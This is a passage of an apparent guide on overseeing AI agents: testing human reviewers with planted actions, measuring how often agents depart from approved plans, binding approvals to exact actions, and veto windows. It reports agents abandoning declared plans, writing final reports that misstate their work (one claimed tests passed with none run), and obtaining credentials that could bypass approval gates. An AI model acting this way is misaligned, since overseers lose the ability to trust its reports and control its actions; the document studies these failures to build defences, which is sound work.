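1. **Collect realistic examples.** Past incidents and near misses are good sources. Two people should decide independently whether a good reviewer would stop each one, and the builder should drop any they disagree about. Opinions differ more than one might expect. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the most relaxed one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45.
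2. **Make sure the planted action can't run.** As in Anthropic's experiment, the software should change only what the reviewer sees. It then has to show the real request that the plant replaced, because nobody has reviewed that one yet.
3. **Place the plants at random, including late in long sessions.** One in 50 prompts is a reasonable start, since reviewers who meet them constantly will begin to look for them. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when.
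4. **Record each answer, the time taken and the number of earlier prompts.**
5. **Measure false alarms.** A second person can go through the ordinary requests that reviewers refused and decide which were harmless. The false-alarm rate is that number divided by all the harmless requests.
6. **Give the same plants to the automatic checker.** A table like the one for Anthropic's experiment will show whether the person catches anything that the checker misses.

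When harmful requests are rare, false alarms can far outnumber catches, as with StepSafe. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer with the same catch and false-alarm rates as Yan's first group would stop 3 of them and about 59 harmless ones.

Small tests give very rough answers. The table shows the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fits the result:

| Planted actions | If reviewers catch half | If reviewers catch nine in ten |
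|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 60–98% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 70–97% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 79–96% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 87–93% |

Testing reviewers with ten planted actions can reveal a disastrous miss rate but little else. About 100 are enough for most decisions. If reviewers catch every planted action, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 planted actions, 5% after 60 and 1% after 300.

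Comparing two previews takes more plants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, a builder needs about 93 plants for each preview. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes nearly 390 for each. The same numbers apply to comparing early and late prompts.

These calculations treat each plant as an independent test, but a careless reviewer will miss several. To correct for this, the builder should divide the total number of plants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of plants each reviewer sees and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike one person's results are. With ρ at 0.2, 100 plants are equivalent to about 36 independent ones if 10 reviewers share them, and about 83 if 50 do. A team with three reviewers can learn how those three perform, but not how the next person it hires will.

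Planting can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If it holds, telling reviewers about each plant they miss will make them more careful for a short while. That is useful in daily work, but the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate on days without plants.

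## Measuring whether agents carry out the plans they showed

Even a reviewer who finds every flaw in a plan has no control if the agent then does something else. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared agents' plans with their actions and found large gaps. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as following a plan.

### Same steps, same order, same outcome

Suppose an agent shows this plan for a shared folder of photos: copy the folder to an archive drive, check the copy, delete the original, and email the team the new location. The overseer approves it. Here are three ways the run could go:

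| What the agent does | Same steps | Same order | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the original before checking the copy | Yes | No | Yes, if the copy happens to be complete |
| Takes all four steps in order, but the copy leaves out files with accented names and the check misses this | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds a complete copy already on the drive and skips the copying | No | Yes, for the other three | Yes |

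The first run is the most likely to go unnoticed because all the photos are there, but the agent took a risk that the overseer hadn't accepted. The third run departed from the plan for a good reason.

An agent can follow a bad plan perfectly, or abandon its plan and still meet the user's goal. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separately scores the quality of an agent's plan, how closely the agent followed it, and whether the agent met the user's goal.

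### How often agents keep to their plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurement of the mismatch between agents' plans and their actions, which they call the plan declaration–execution gap. Three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) each wrote a plan, then worked in the usual ReAct way, choosing one action at a time with the plan in view but free to depart from it.

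A rule-based program then compared each plan with the log. It dropped any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then searched the log for an action matching each remaining step. A run passed only if every step appeared in the planned order, though extra actions between steps were allowed. In one run, the plan was to fetch a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to the wrong countertop first, but the run still passed.

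The table gives the share of runs that passed, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest:

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Website tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| Website tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |
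| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, 22–45%, for three of the four sets.)

Long plans score badly partly because missing one step fails the whole plan. If an agent had an 80% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, it would keep a whole five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The Mind2Web results fall at about that rate as plans get longer, but the household results fall much faster, so something else must also be lowering them. One cause may be the limit of 24 actions per run, which leaves little room for detours when the plan has ten steps.

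The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The program is probably no worse a judge than another person would be, but people evidently find it hard to tell whether an agent followed a plan written in ordinary sentences.

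The study also left out the leading closed models, which may do better. The program counts a sensible correction as a failure, such as skipping the sink after finding the mug already clean.

### Making the software follow the plan

Oota and colleagues also ran the same tasks with four executors, programs that control the order of work themselves instead of leaving it to the model:

- The fixed-list executor takes the steps one by one and never changes the list.
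- The sequential executor lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker.
- The search executor writes up to four rival plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a model pick the best result.

These executors follow the order set by the plan's structure by design, so the researchers didn't test whether they did, but they measured how much of each plan was completed. The fixed-list executor completed 86–93% of its steps on the household chores but about 30% on the software repairs, where it finished 1% of its plans. With DeepSeek it still fixed 37% of the bugs, so nearly all its successful runs must have left part of the plan undone. If an overseer approves a plan because it ends with a careful check, the agent may never reach that check.

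The table shows how often DeepSeek completed the task:

| Tasks | Plan in view, not enforced | Fixed list | Best executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 92% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |
| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 58% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 44% (hierarchical) |

An overseer can't get all of the impressive gains in the last column, because search needs a fresh start for every rival plan, and nobody can reset a production database or unsend an email. Only the fixed-list executor runs what the overseer approved. It gave DeepSeek small gains on three sets and hurt it on WebArena, but it raised the success of Gemma, the weakest model, from 15% to 52% on the household chores. The hierarchical executor may be the best compromise, since it reached 84% on the household chores with DeepSeek and doesn't need to start over.

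A plan's apparent quality was also a poor predictor of success. When another model rated the household plans from 0 to 3, the correlation between a plan's rating and the run's success never exceeded 0.18.

### What happens in coding sessions

Two studies of coding agents also found frequent departures, but they give a less gloomy view of what departures do.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, with four models including GPT-5 mini. Here the plan came from the instructions, not from the agent. It had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Each run gets three scores from 0 to 1:

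- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number planned.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases, planned or not, that the plan and the run contain between them.

The overall score is the cube root of coverage, fidelity and order multiplied together. In one run that failed to fix its bug, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had looked at the code. Coverage and fidelity were 1, but only three of the four phases were in sequence, so order was 0.75 and the overall score was 0.91. In another run that failed to fix its bug, the agent went straight from finding the code to patching it. A missing phase lowers both coverage and order, so this run scored 0.5 on each and 0.63 overall.

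The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the planned order but added phases, mostly by running the project's existing tests, which is useful. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed runs complied slightly more than its successful ones, though the difference could be chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs complied significantly more than failed ones.

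Departing from the plan sometimes let an agent complete its task. When the researchers removed the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Much of that was luck, since agents behave differently from run to run. But in the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had made the model write a test to reproduce the bug, the test was wrong, and the agent got stuck trying to pass it. The researchers also suspect that some models had seen the solutions during training. Overall, every model still did better with the plan than without it.

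Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised success for all four models. Such reminders take little effort, and their effect is consistent with the idea that a plan loses influence as the conversation grows. The average overall score with reminders still ranged from 0.92 for Devstral-small's successful runs down to 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1's failed ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance should be monitored rather than maximised.

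The other study is the closest there is to evidence about leading commercial agents in daily use. For *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 recorded sessions from real developers, 83% of them with Claude Code. They sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

divergence = 1 − (longest part of the plan found in the log in the same order) / (length of the plan)

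If the plan is "read, write, run, write" and the log is "read, read, write, write", three of the four planned steps appear in order, so divergence is 0.25. Across the 2,646 sessions with a recognisable plan, divergence averaged 0.36. Agents never carried out 28% of the steps they had announced.

Divergence didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but this is only partly reassuring. The comparison used six broad types of action, so it treated deleting the wrong folder the same as deleting the right one and missed the departures that matter most. A typical log also had 59 actions against six planned steps, and a log that long will contain many short sequences by chance. True divergence is therefore probably higher than measured. The plans also included intentions that the agent announced partway through, so the results don't show how closely agents follow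 a single plan approved at the start.

Measurements consistently show that agents often depart from their plans, but the results conflict on whether this does any harm. I suspect the results would conflict less if researchers separated departures by consequence, since an extra test run and a deletion on the wrong server both lower a compliance score.

### Why the agent's own account won't do

An agent's final report is an unreliable way to check whether it followed its plan, because the report is least accurate when the agent has departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions in their final reports. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log, but the further it had strayed, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained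 no test run, only searches through the test files.

Agents' announcements of their very next action are much more reliable, at least in a narrow setting. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When the model put its decision on a labelled line, the two differed in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When a simple program had to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26%, mostly because the program picked the wrong phrase from sentences that weighed several moves. A gap measured from free text may therefore come from parsing errors rather than the agent's behaviour.

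Even for a single action, the preview should show the tool call and not just the accompanying message. In the safety tests of *Lumen-bench* (2026), 8.6% of substantive tool calls came with text that refused or objected to what the call did. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and about 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls, so the tests couldn't measure whether their text would match their actions.

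### Robots with the right plan and the wrong motion

Some robot models write a short plan before they move. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that these plans were usually right. On familiar tasks the plans were 100% accurate, and most failures came from the robot's movements. In one example, the robot wrote that it would pick up the soup but then grasped the cream cheese, so an overseer who read the plan would have had no reason to object.

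Their method, called SEAL, checks the motion against the words before the robot moves:

1. The model writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten different action sequences for that step. These vary because the model has some randomness in it.
3. A simulator plays each one forward to the point where the model would write its next step.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at the image from the start of the task, the predicted final image and the written step. It answers yes or no to whether the step has been achieved.
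5. The robot runs the first sequence that gets a yes.

SEAL succeeded 94–97% of the time on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat the other methods by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the camera angle and background lowered every method's success rate, but SEAL still succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 points more than the next best method. Inference with ten candidates took 347 milliseconds.

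All these results come from simulation, and the predictions came from copies of the same simulator. A real robot would need a digital copy of its surroundings or a model that predicts what its actions will do. Bolla's chunk checker, which also relied on simulation, lost much of its benefit when objects in the copy were about 3 mm out of place. The real-world gain could therefore be a lot smaller.

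SEAL can also only choose among the sequences it is given. If all ten grasp the cream cheese, none carries out the plan, and a builder should have the robot stop and ask. GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact or hidden objects. It also gets no images from between the start and the end, so SEAL could choose a motion that swings past someone's face on the way to the soup. SEAL makes the outcome more likely to match the plan, but the robot still needs a separate check for collisions.

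### When a departure should stop the agent

If the software stopped an agent every time it departed from its plan, it would soon exhaust the overseer. A typical coding session has about ten times as many actions as planned steps, and most of the extra actions are harmless. But the software has to identify the harmful ones before the run ends.

The rules for sending a changed plan back to the overseer apply when the agent announces the change. Often it doesn't, and the software sees only the next tool call. It then has to compare that call with the approved plan. For the six-step database migration described earlier, the comparison might work like this:

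| Departure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent steps change places | Creates the new customer table before the backup | Continue |
| A check moves behind the step it protects | Deletes the old database before checking the copy | Hold |
| An added read | Looks up the free space on the new server | Continue and log |
| An added read of something sensitive | Opens a file of passwords | Hold |
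| An added write in the agent's own scratch folder | Saves a temporary list of table names | Continue and log |
| Any other added write | Changes the firewall so that the servers can connect | Hold |
| A new target | Copies the records to a different server | Hold |
| A skipped step | Never makes the backup | Hold the first later step that relies on it |

Order matters only where one step relies on another, so the plan should state these dependencies ("step 6 needs steps 1 and 5"), and the overseer should approve them along with the steps. Otherwise the software can't distinguish a harmless reordering from a dangerous one.

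Reads are usually safe, but a web request can leak private data through its URL, so the software should treat requests to unfamiliar sites as writes. A read can also be the first sign that an agent is about to do harm. The PocketOS agent needed a token before it could delete anything, so pausing the agent before it read credentials unrelated to its task might have prevented the deletion.

An action should be held if its target is new, even if it has the same name as an approved step. Comparing actions only by broad category would miss this departure from the plan.

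Skipped steps are hard to handle because there is no call to hold. An agent that hasn't made a planned backup may still be about to make it, so the software has to wait until the agent attempts something that depends on the backup, such as the deletion. If nothing depends on the missing step, the software can log it.

### Measuring the match rate of one's own agent

Published rates vary too much to borrow. A builder can measure a particular agent as follows:

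1. Have the agent write each step in a fixed format, with the type of action, the exact target, whether it changes anything, and which earlier steps it needs. Save the version that the overseer approved.

2. Log the calls at the point where they run. The model's request isn't always the same as what runs: *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that Claude Code's shell tool altered 12% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text.

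3. Match the log to the approved plan and not to the latest one. The judges that Jia and colleagues built score an agent against its revised plan once it has replanned. That is fair when the question is whether the agent works well, but an agent that quietly rewrites its plan every few minutes could get a perfect score.

4. Report several numbers, because each hides something. The useful ones are the share of planned steps that ran, the share that ran in order, the share of runs that kept the whole plan, and the share that ended in the expected state. Count added writes and new targets separately. If an agent keeps five steps of a six-step plan and skips the backup, a score of 83% is misleading.

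5. Check the outcome with something other than the agent. For the photo folder, the software could compare the list of files before and after.

6. Find out how much matching happens by accident. Compare each plan with the log of a different run of about the same length. If the wrong logs match 50% of the steps and the right ones 65%, the matching rules are too loose to show much.

7. Have two people judge about 100 runs without seeing the program's verdict. If they disagree as often as the two in Oota and colleagues' study, the definition of a step needs tightening. Broad phases are much easier to agree on. In Liu and colleagues' study, two people and the program labelled 320 actions almost identically, with a kappa of 0.99. The price is that a phase such as "patch" doesn't include the target.

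8. Break the results down by plan length, and include failed and unfinished runs. If the rate collapses beyond six steps, ask for approval in stages of five or so.

9. Read every departure that added a write or changed a target, and decide whether the overseer would have allowed it. These are the ones to turn into rules. As with planted actions, finding none proves little in a small test: after 100 clean runs the true rate could still be about 3%, too high for an agent that can delete customer records.

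10. Repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or the plan format. Try it with periodic reminders of the plan too, since they cost little.

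## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An agent can keep to its plan and still do something the overseer never approved, because things can change between when the agent shows an action and when it runs. The action's arguments can change, as when an office manager approves an order for 2 boxes of paper, but the software then has the model write the order out again and the new order is for 20. The target can change too, as when someone approves an email to the "project team" list and a colleague adds an outside contractor to the list before the email goes out. Sometimes only the circumstances change. A bookkeeper approves the payment of a plumber's invoice, a colleague pays the same invoice by phone, and the agent then pays it again, with the same amount and account number that the bookkeeper saw.

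Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks something, then acts on it later as if nothing had changed. With a gate, the gap includes the time the overseer takes to read the preview and any time the request spends waiting. In the busy queue described earlier, that averaged six minutes.

Agents have this problem even without an approval gate. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, such as a calendar, that could have changed in the meantime. They timed such pairs of calls and found an average gap of 1.7 seconds, which would be far longer if the agent had to wait for a human reviewer.

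### Binding an approval to one action

Payment law offers a model for binding an approval to a specific action. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the approval code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend this idea to every kind of tool call. They built a gateway that runs on a separate computer, out of the agent's reach, and works roughly like this:

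1. It resolves the action completely. A relative folder name becomes a full path, and a shortcut becomes the file it points to. "The plumber" would have to become an account number.
2. It records the material parameters, meaning the ones that could affect the decision, in a standard format. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.
3. It shows the overseer exactly what it recorded. The agent's own explanation goes in a separate box marked as untrusted.
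4. At release, it runs the stored action. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ, the gateway refuses.
5. It marks the approval as used, so the same approval can't release a second action.
6. It lets the approval expire if nobody uses it in time.

How long an approval should last depends on how fast the facts behind the decision go out of date. An approval to buy shares might last a minute, and one to archive old photos might last a week. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes similar time limits for releasing software and manufacturing hardware, with another check just before the release, but reports no results from real use.

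Binding adds very little delay. The gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the answer, not counting network delay or the time the person took to respond.

Many toolkits for building agents don't ensure by default that the approved action is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the overseer had approved, and a fourth did so unless somebody altered its stored data. With the other four, something could change the action after approval. With five of the eight, an approval worked a second time if the software went back to an earlier saved state. A builder can test for both faults in an afternoon by editing the saved arguments while a call is on hold and by restoring an old state after the call has run.

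### A payment, field by field

Suppose an agent asks to pay a plumber's invoice, and the bookkeeper approves it 19 minutes later. The gate then compares the approved record with the payment it is about to send and with the company's accounts:

| Field | Approved | At release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | 20481157 | 20481157 | Match |
| Payee's name | Hartley Plumbing Ltd | HARTLEY PLUMBING LTD | Ignore the capitals |
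| Amount | £1,840.00 | £1840 | Match |
| Account to pay from | Business current | Business current | Match |
| Agent's explanation | "Boiler repair" | "July invoice" | Don't compare |
| Age of the request | Limit of 1 hour | 19 minutes | Still valid |
| Invoice 2071 | Unpaid | Paid at 10:42 | Cancel |

In the last row, the payment is exactly what the bookkeeper approved, so a gate that compared only the tool call would release it. This gate catches the duplicate because it looks up the invoice again. The builder has to decide in advance which facts the gate will look up, and a good way to choose them is to ask what would have made the reviewer refuse.

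A field may differ between the approved action and the one that runs if no change in it could matter to the reviewer. Different capitalization in the payee's name is harmless, but a new account number should always cancel the payment, even if the name stays the same. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, notes that the payment rule doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and gives the international account number as one option. The account number is safer than a name because two companies can share a name.

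Sometimes nobody knows the final amount at the time of approval. The European Banking Federation asked the EBA about such card purchases. For an agent, the simplest solution is for the overseer to approve a limit, such as "up to £1,900", as with the server addresses in the database migration.

A payment can also go out twice if the connection fails after the bank accepts it but before the agent receives confirmation, and the agent tries again. The gate should attach a unique reference to each approved payment so that a bank that supports such references can recognise the retry and ignore it.

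### Describing the action without the agent's help

Binding an approval to a stored action achieves little if the agent writes the description that the reviewer reads. The agent could describe a different action, and the gate would still release the stored one.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this for agents that operate a web browser by showing an approval card before the browser submits a form. Ordinary code reads the form itself, rather than relying on the button's label or the model's summary, and extracts the type of action, the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any attached file. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it, with "Deny" as the most prominent choice. It includes a warning if the user's request didn't mention the amount or an outside recipient, or if the user only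 asked the agent to read something and it is trying to submit a form.

As the form leaves the browser, the software compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones. If either has changed in more than formatting, it cancels the action and shows the card again. The full design also compares the type of action and the destination. The comparison ignores spaces and capitals in the recipient and checks only the digits of the amount, so it would miss a change from £18.40 to £1,840. Converting both amounts to pence first would avoid this problem.

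The researchers tested the card on 24 web tasks, 13 of which contained a trap, such as a form that sent money to the wrong person. Across 293 runs with five models, the results were:

| Approval | Harmful actions completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

On some of the pages, the recipient changed after approval. These got past the ordinary prompt, but the check at release stopped them.

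A simple program played the reviewer in place of a person and refused every action that came with a warning, so the 0% means the software warned about or blocked every harmful action the agents attempted. Real reviewers would let some harmful actions through, as Anthropic's testers did.

Kodathala and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 15 language models as reviewers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description, and 98% when they read a card built from the call itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none with the description. Most of those refusals occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text instead of real contents. Only the card showed this text, and the models reasonably objected to sending it.

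### Recording the evidence and the policy

Reviewers usually base their decision on more than the action. Someone who approves a change to a company's software has probably looked at the test results and has to follow the company's rules on who may approve what. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, October 2026) proposes storing a digest of the software change with the approval, along with a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the policy in force.

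The agent can't make the change itself, because only a separate program, the adapter, holds the necessary password. Before it acts, the adapter checks four conditions:

- The run went through the approval step that the policy requires for the route it took.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version that the system fixed when the request began.
- The change is identical to the one the reviewer approved, including any edits they made.
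- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the policy allows that in this case.

All of this works only if the agent can't get credentials that let it act without the adapter. PocketOS's agent found a token on the developer's machine that had full rights, so it could have bypassed any adapter.

The design still has gaps. If the company tightens its policy while a request is waiting, the adapter applies the old version. The four conditions also don't require the adapter to collect the evidence again, so a security warning that arrives after approval won't stop the change. A short expiry time would reduce both risks, and a builder could have the adapter collect the most important evidence again.

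Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't tried the design in a working system, but they replayed 271,035 recorded decisions about software changes, translations and writing suggestions. Wherever the original content survived, its digest matched. The part that checks the route through a plan also judged 999 made-up plans correctly. These tests show that the records are feasible, but they don't cover whether an agent could get around the adapter.

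The replay also gave a good reason not to reuse approvals. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the system had reused an earlier decision whenever the recorded context matched exactly. For translations, this would have skipped 17% of reviews, but in about a third of those the person had actually decided differently. For writing suggestions, it would have skipped 72% of reviews, and the person had decided differently in 38% of those. Either people are inconsistent or the recorded context left out something that mattered to them. Under 1% of software changes matched an earlier case.

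### Changes that nobody intended as an attack

A command can stay the same while the files it reads change. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public software projects. In each, he picked a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment script, and traced the other files it used. Developers changed at least one file in these sets on 542 occasions. On 296 of those occasions (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so an approval tied only to that file would have remained valid. One project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share is 43.6%.

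The safest remedy is to run the exact snapshot of the project that the reviewer approved. Some tools, such as Terraform, which sets up cloud servers, can also save a plan and apply it later. An approval meant to last for weeks has to cover every file the command reads. In Hossen's data, that would have meant asking for approval again after about one in ten sets of changes.

The gate should get the list of those files from the deployment tool rather than rely on the agent for it. Two coding agents covered everything necessary in 59 of 62 attempts, but two of the three failures were approvals for a Terraform deployment that covered none of its 42 Terraform files.

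OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, has a narrower version of this protection. According to its documentation page *exec approvals*, the software tries to tie an approved script to one file and won't run the script if that file changes. It also won't run the script if it can't identify a single file, according to *exec approvals advanced*. This is a sensible default, but the script may still read other files that have changed.

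Agents that work from a screen have less time, because pages load and messages pop up while the model is generating its answer. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave an agent the same changing screenshots in two versions of a test. The agent succeeded 96% of the time when the task paused until it answered, and 29% when the task kept running.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) released NightWatch in November with the paper *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*. NightWatch adds a small model that watches the screen while a larger one carries out the task. Just before a click, the small model checks whether the target is still there and not covered. If the check fails, the software discards the click and the agent looks at the screen again. The system also interrupts the agent's reasoning when something important appears, such as an error message, and ends the agent's wait as soon as a page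 finishes loading.

On ordinary desktop tasks, the share of steps with an outdated action fell from 17.4% to 8.3% with the larger of two agents. NightWatch discarded only 0.03 actions per task, too few to explain much of the drop, which probably came mostly from better timing of the agent's observations. Discarding actions mattered more on web pages that change constantly. There, NightWatch discarded an action on about 6% of steps, and when the researchers switched this off, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

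The check before each action took about a quarter of a second. Desktop tasks still finished sooner on average, in 615 seconds instead of 666, because the agent spent less time waiting. NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can choose an action, because every action is then out of date before it runs.

A stricter check isn't necessarily better. Su and colleagues also tested a method that compares the pixels around the target before each click. On the changing web pages, the larger agent succeeded 33.3% of the time with this method and 39.5% with no check, a small difference for 49 tasks. The pixel check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that mattered. A gate would have the same problem if it cancelled a payment because the capitalization of one letter had changed.

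Chen and Wang tried updating the action instead of discarding it. In one of their tests, an agent had to click on a moving balloon. It always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position, and always hit when the software updated the position just before the click. But the updated click isn't the one the overseer approved, so the preview should name the object, as in "click the blue balloon", and the binding should allow the coordinates to change but not the object.

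Even a check at release leaves a small gap before the action takes effect. Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap between reading something and acting on it from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 by combining the two calls into one. The overseer can approve a combined action such as "pay invoice 2071 if it is still unpaid". Ideally, the service that carries out the action checks the condition itself, so that nothing can change between the check and the action.

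Their attempts to find risky pairs of calls automatically were much less successful. The detector caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. With all their fixes together, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%. They used GPT-4o, which is now old, so a current model might detect more. A builder who knows the tools can also list the pairs by hand.

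### What binding can't fix

Binding doesn't prevent mistaken approvals. If the bookkeeper approves an invoice for work that the plumber never did, the gate will pay it. Kodathala and colleagues proved mathematically that their gateway runs only what the person approved, provided that the person decides from the card. But a person can still miss something on the card. One of the team's simulated reviewers looked only at the card's main details and sometimes overlooked a difference. An agent that sent this reviewer repeated requests got a harmful action through about half the time, even when the number of requests was limited.

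Binding an approval to a command's exact text also cannot guarantee the command's effect if it downloads and runs other content. The text "Download the installer from this address and run it" stays the same even if the owner of the address replaces the installer, which can happen at any time. The gate can split the command into two steps. First, the agent downloads the installer without running it, and the software records the file's digest. The overseer then approves that copy, preferably after an automatic scan, and the gate runs only the saved file.

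The same approach works for OpenClaw's command to trash everything not on a keep list. The software can list the emails the command would trash, show the number and some examples, and limit the approval to the listed emails. An email that arrives a minute later stays in the inbox, even if it matches the original rule.

Some installers download more files once they start, so even a saved copy doesn't determine everything they will do. The gate can block their network access. If the installer needs the network, the preview should include a line such as "This program will download and run further code that nobody has checked."

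## Gaining time with delays, reversible steps and working stop controls

Requiring approval for every action is impractical when one busy overseer supervises an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. An overseer who responds slowly can still prevent harm if the software delays actions, makes them reversible or limits how many can run before a stop takes effect.

### How long a veto window should be

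A longer veto window gives the overseer more time to cancel a harmful action but also delays all the harmless ones.

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails, and the software holds each reply for w minutes. One reply in 500 is harmful, such as a promise of a refund that the company doesn't owe, and costs $2,000. Given unlimited time, the overseer would cancel 60% of the harmful replies. The time they take over these follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Each minute of delay costs 5 cents per reply, and the overseer never cancels a harmless one. The expected cost per reply, in dollars, is then

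4 × [1 − 0.6 × (1 − e^(−w/10))] + 0.05w

The 4 is the expected loss per reply with no overseer, $2,000 divided by 500.

| Window | Expected loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| 5 minutes | $3.06 | $0.25 | $3.31 |
| 15 minutes | $2.14 | $0.75 | $2.89 |
| 30 minutes | $1.72 | $1.50 | $3.22 |
| 60 minutes | $1.61 | $3.00 | $4.61 |

The best window is about 16 minutes, and an hour is worse than no window at all. In general, the best length is

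w = m × ln(pHr / mc)

where m is the mean time to cancel, p the share of harmful actions, H the loss from each, r the share the overseer would eventually cancel, and c the cost of a minute's delay. If pHr is no larger than mc, a window isn't worth having.

The result depends heavily on r. If the overseer recognised only 13.6% of the harmful replies, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the best window would last less than a minute and save less than a cent per reply. Higher stakes don't justify a much longer window. If each harmful reply cost $20,000, the best window would be 39 minutes, but the harmful replies the overseer never recognises would still cost an average of $16 per reply sent.

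The formula also assumes that someone is always on duty. If the overseer goes home at six, a reply held at 5:55 pm will go out unseen. The timer could run only during working hours, but some customers would then have to wait until morning.

### Staging changes before they become final

Software can let the agent work on a draft and apply all the changes together later, instead of delaying each action separately. In Railway's dashboard, a user can add a service, change a setting and remove a database, then review these edits and discard any of them before pressing "Deploy".

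Undoing an agent's actions works best for changes inside a system that the builder controls. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which software can roll back, from messages and network requests, which it must hold until the work is final. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The flight hold is refundable and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can take back the confirmation email. The email should therefore go out only once the rest of the booking is settled.

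Software often has to prepare to undo an action before running it. In the design described in *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. The software discards the copy once the agent's work becomes final. It labels tools that send external email or make payments as unrecoverable and applies stricter rules to them. *MemTX* (2026) also describes a gate that checks irreversible calls and lets reversible ones through.

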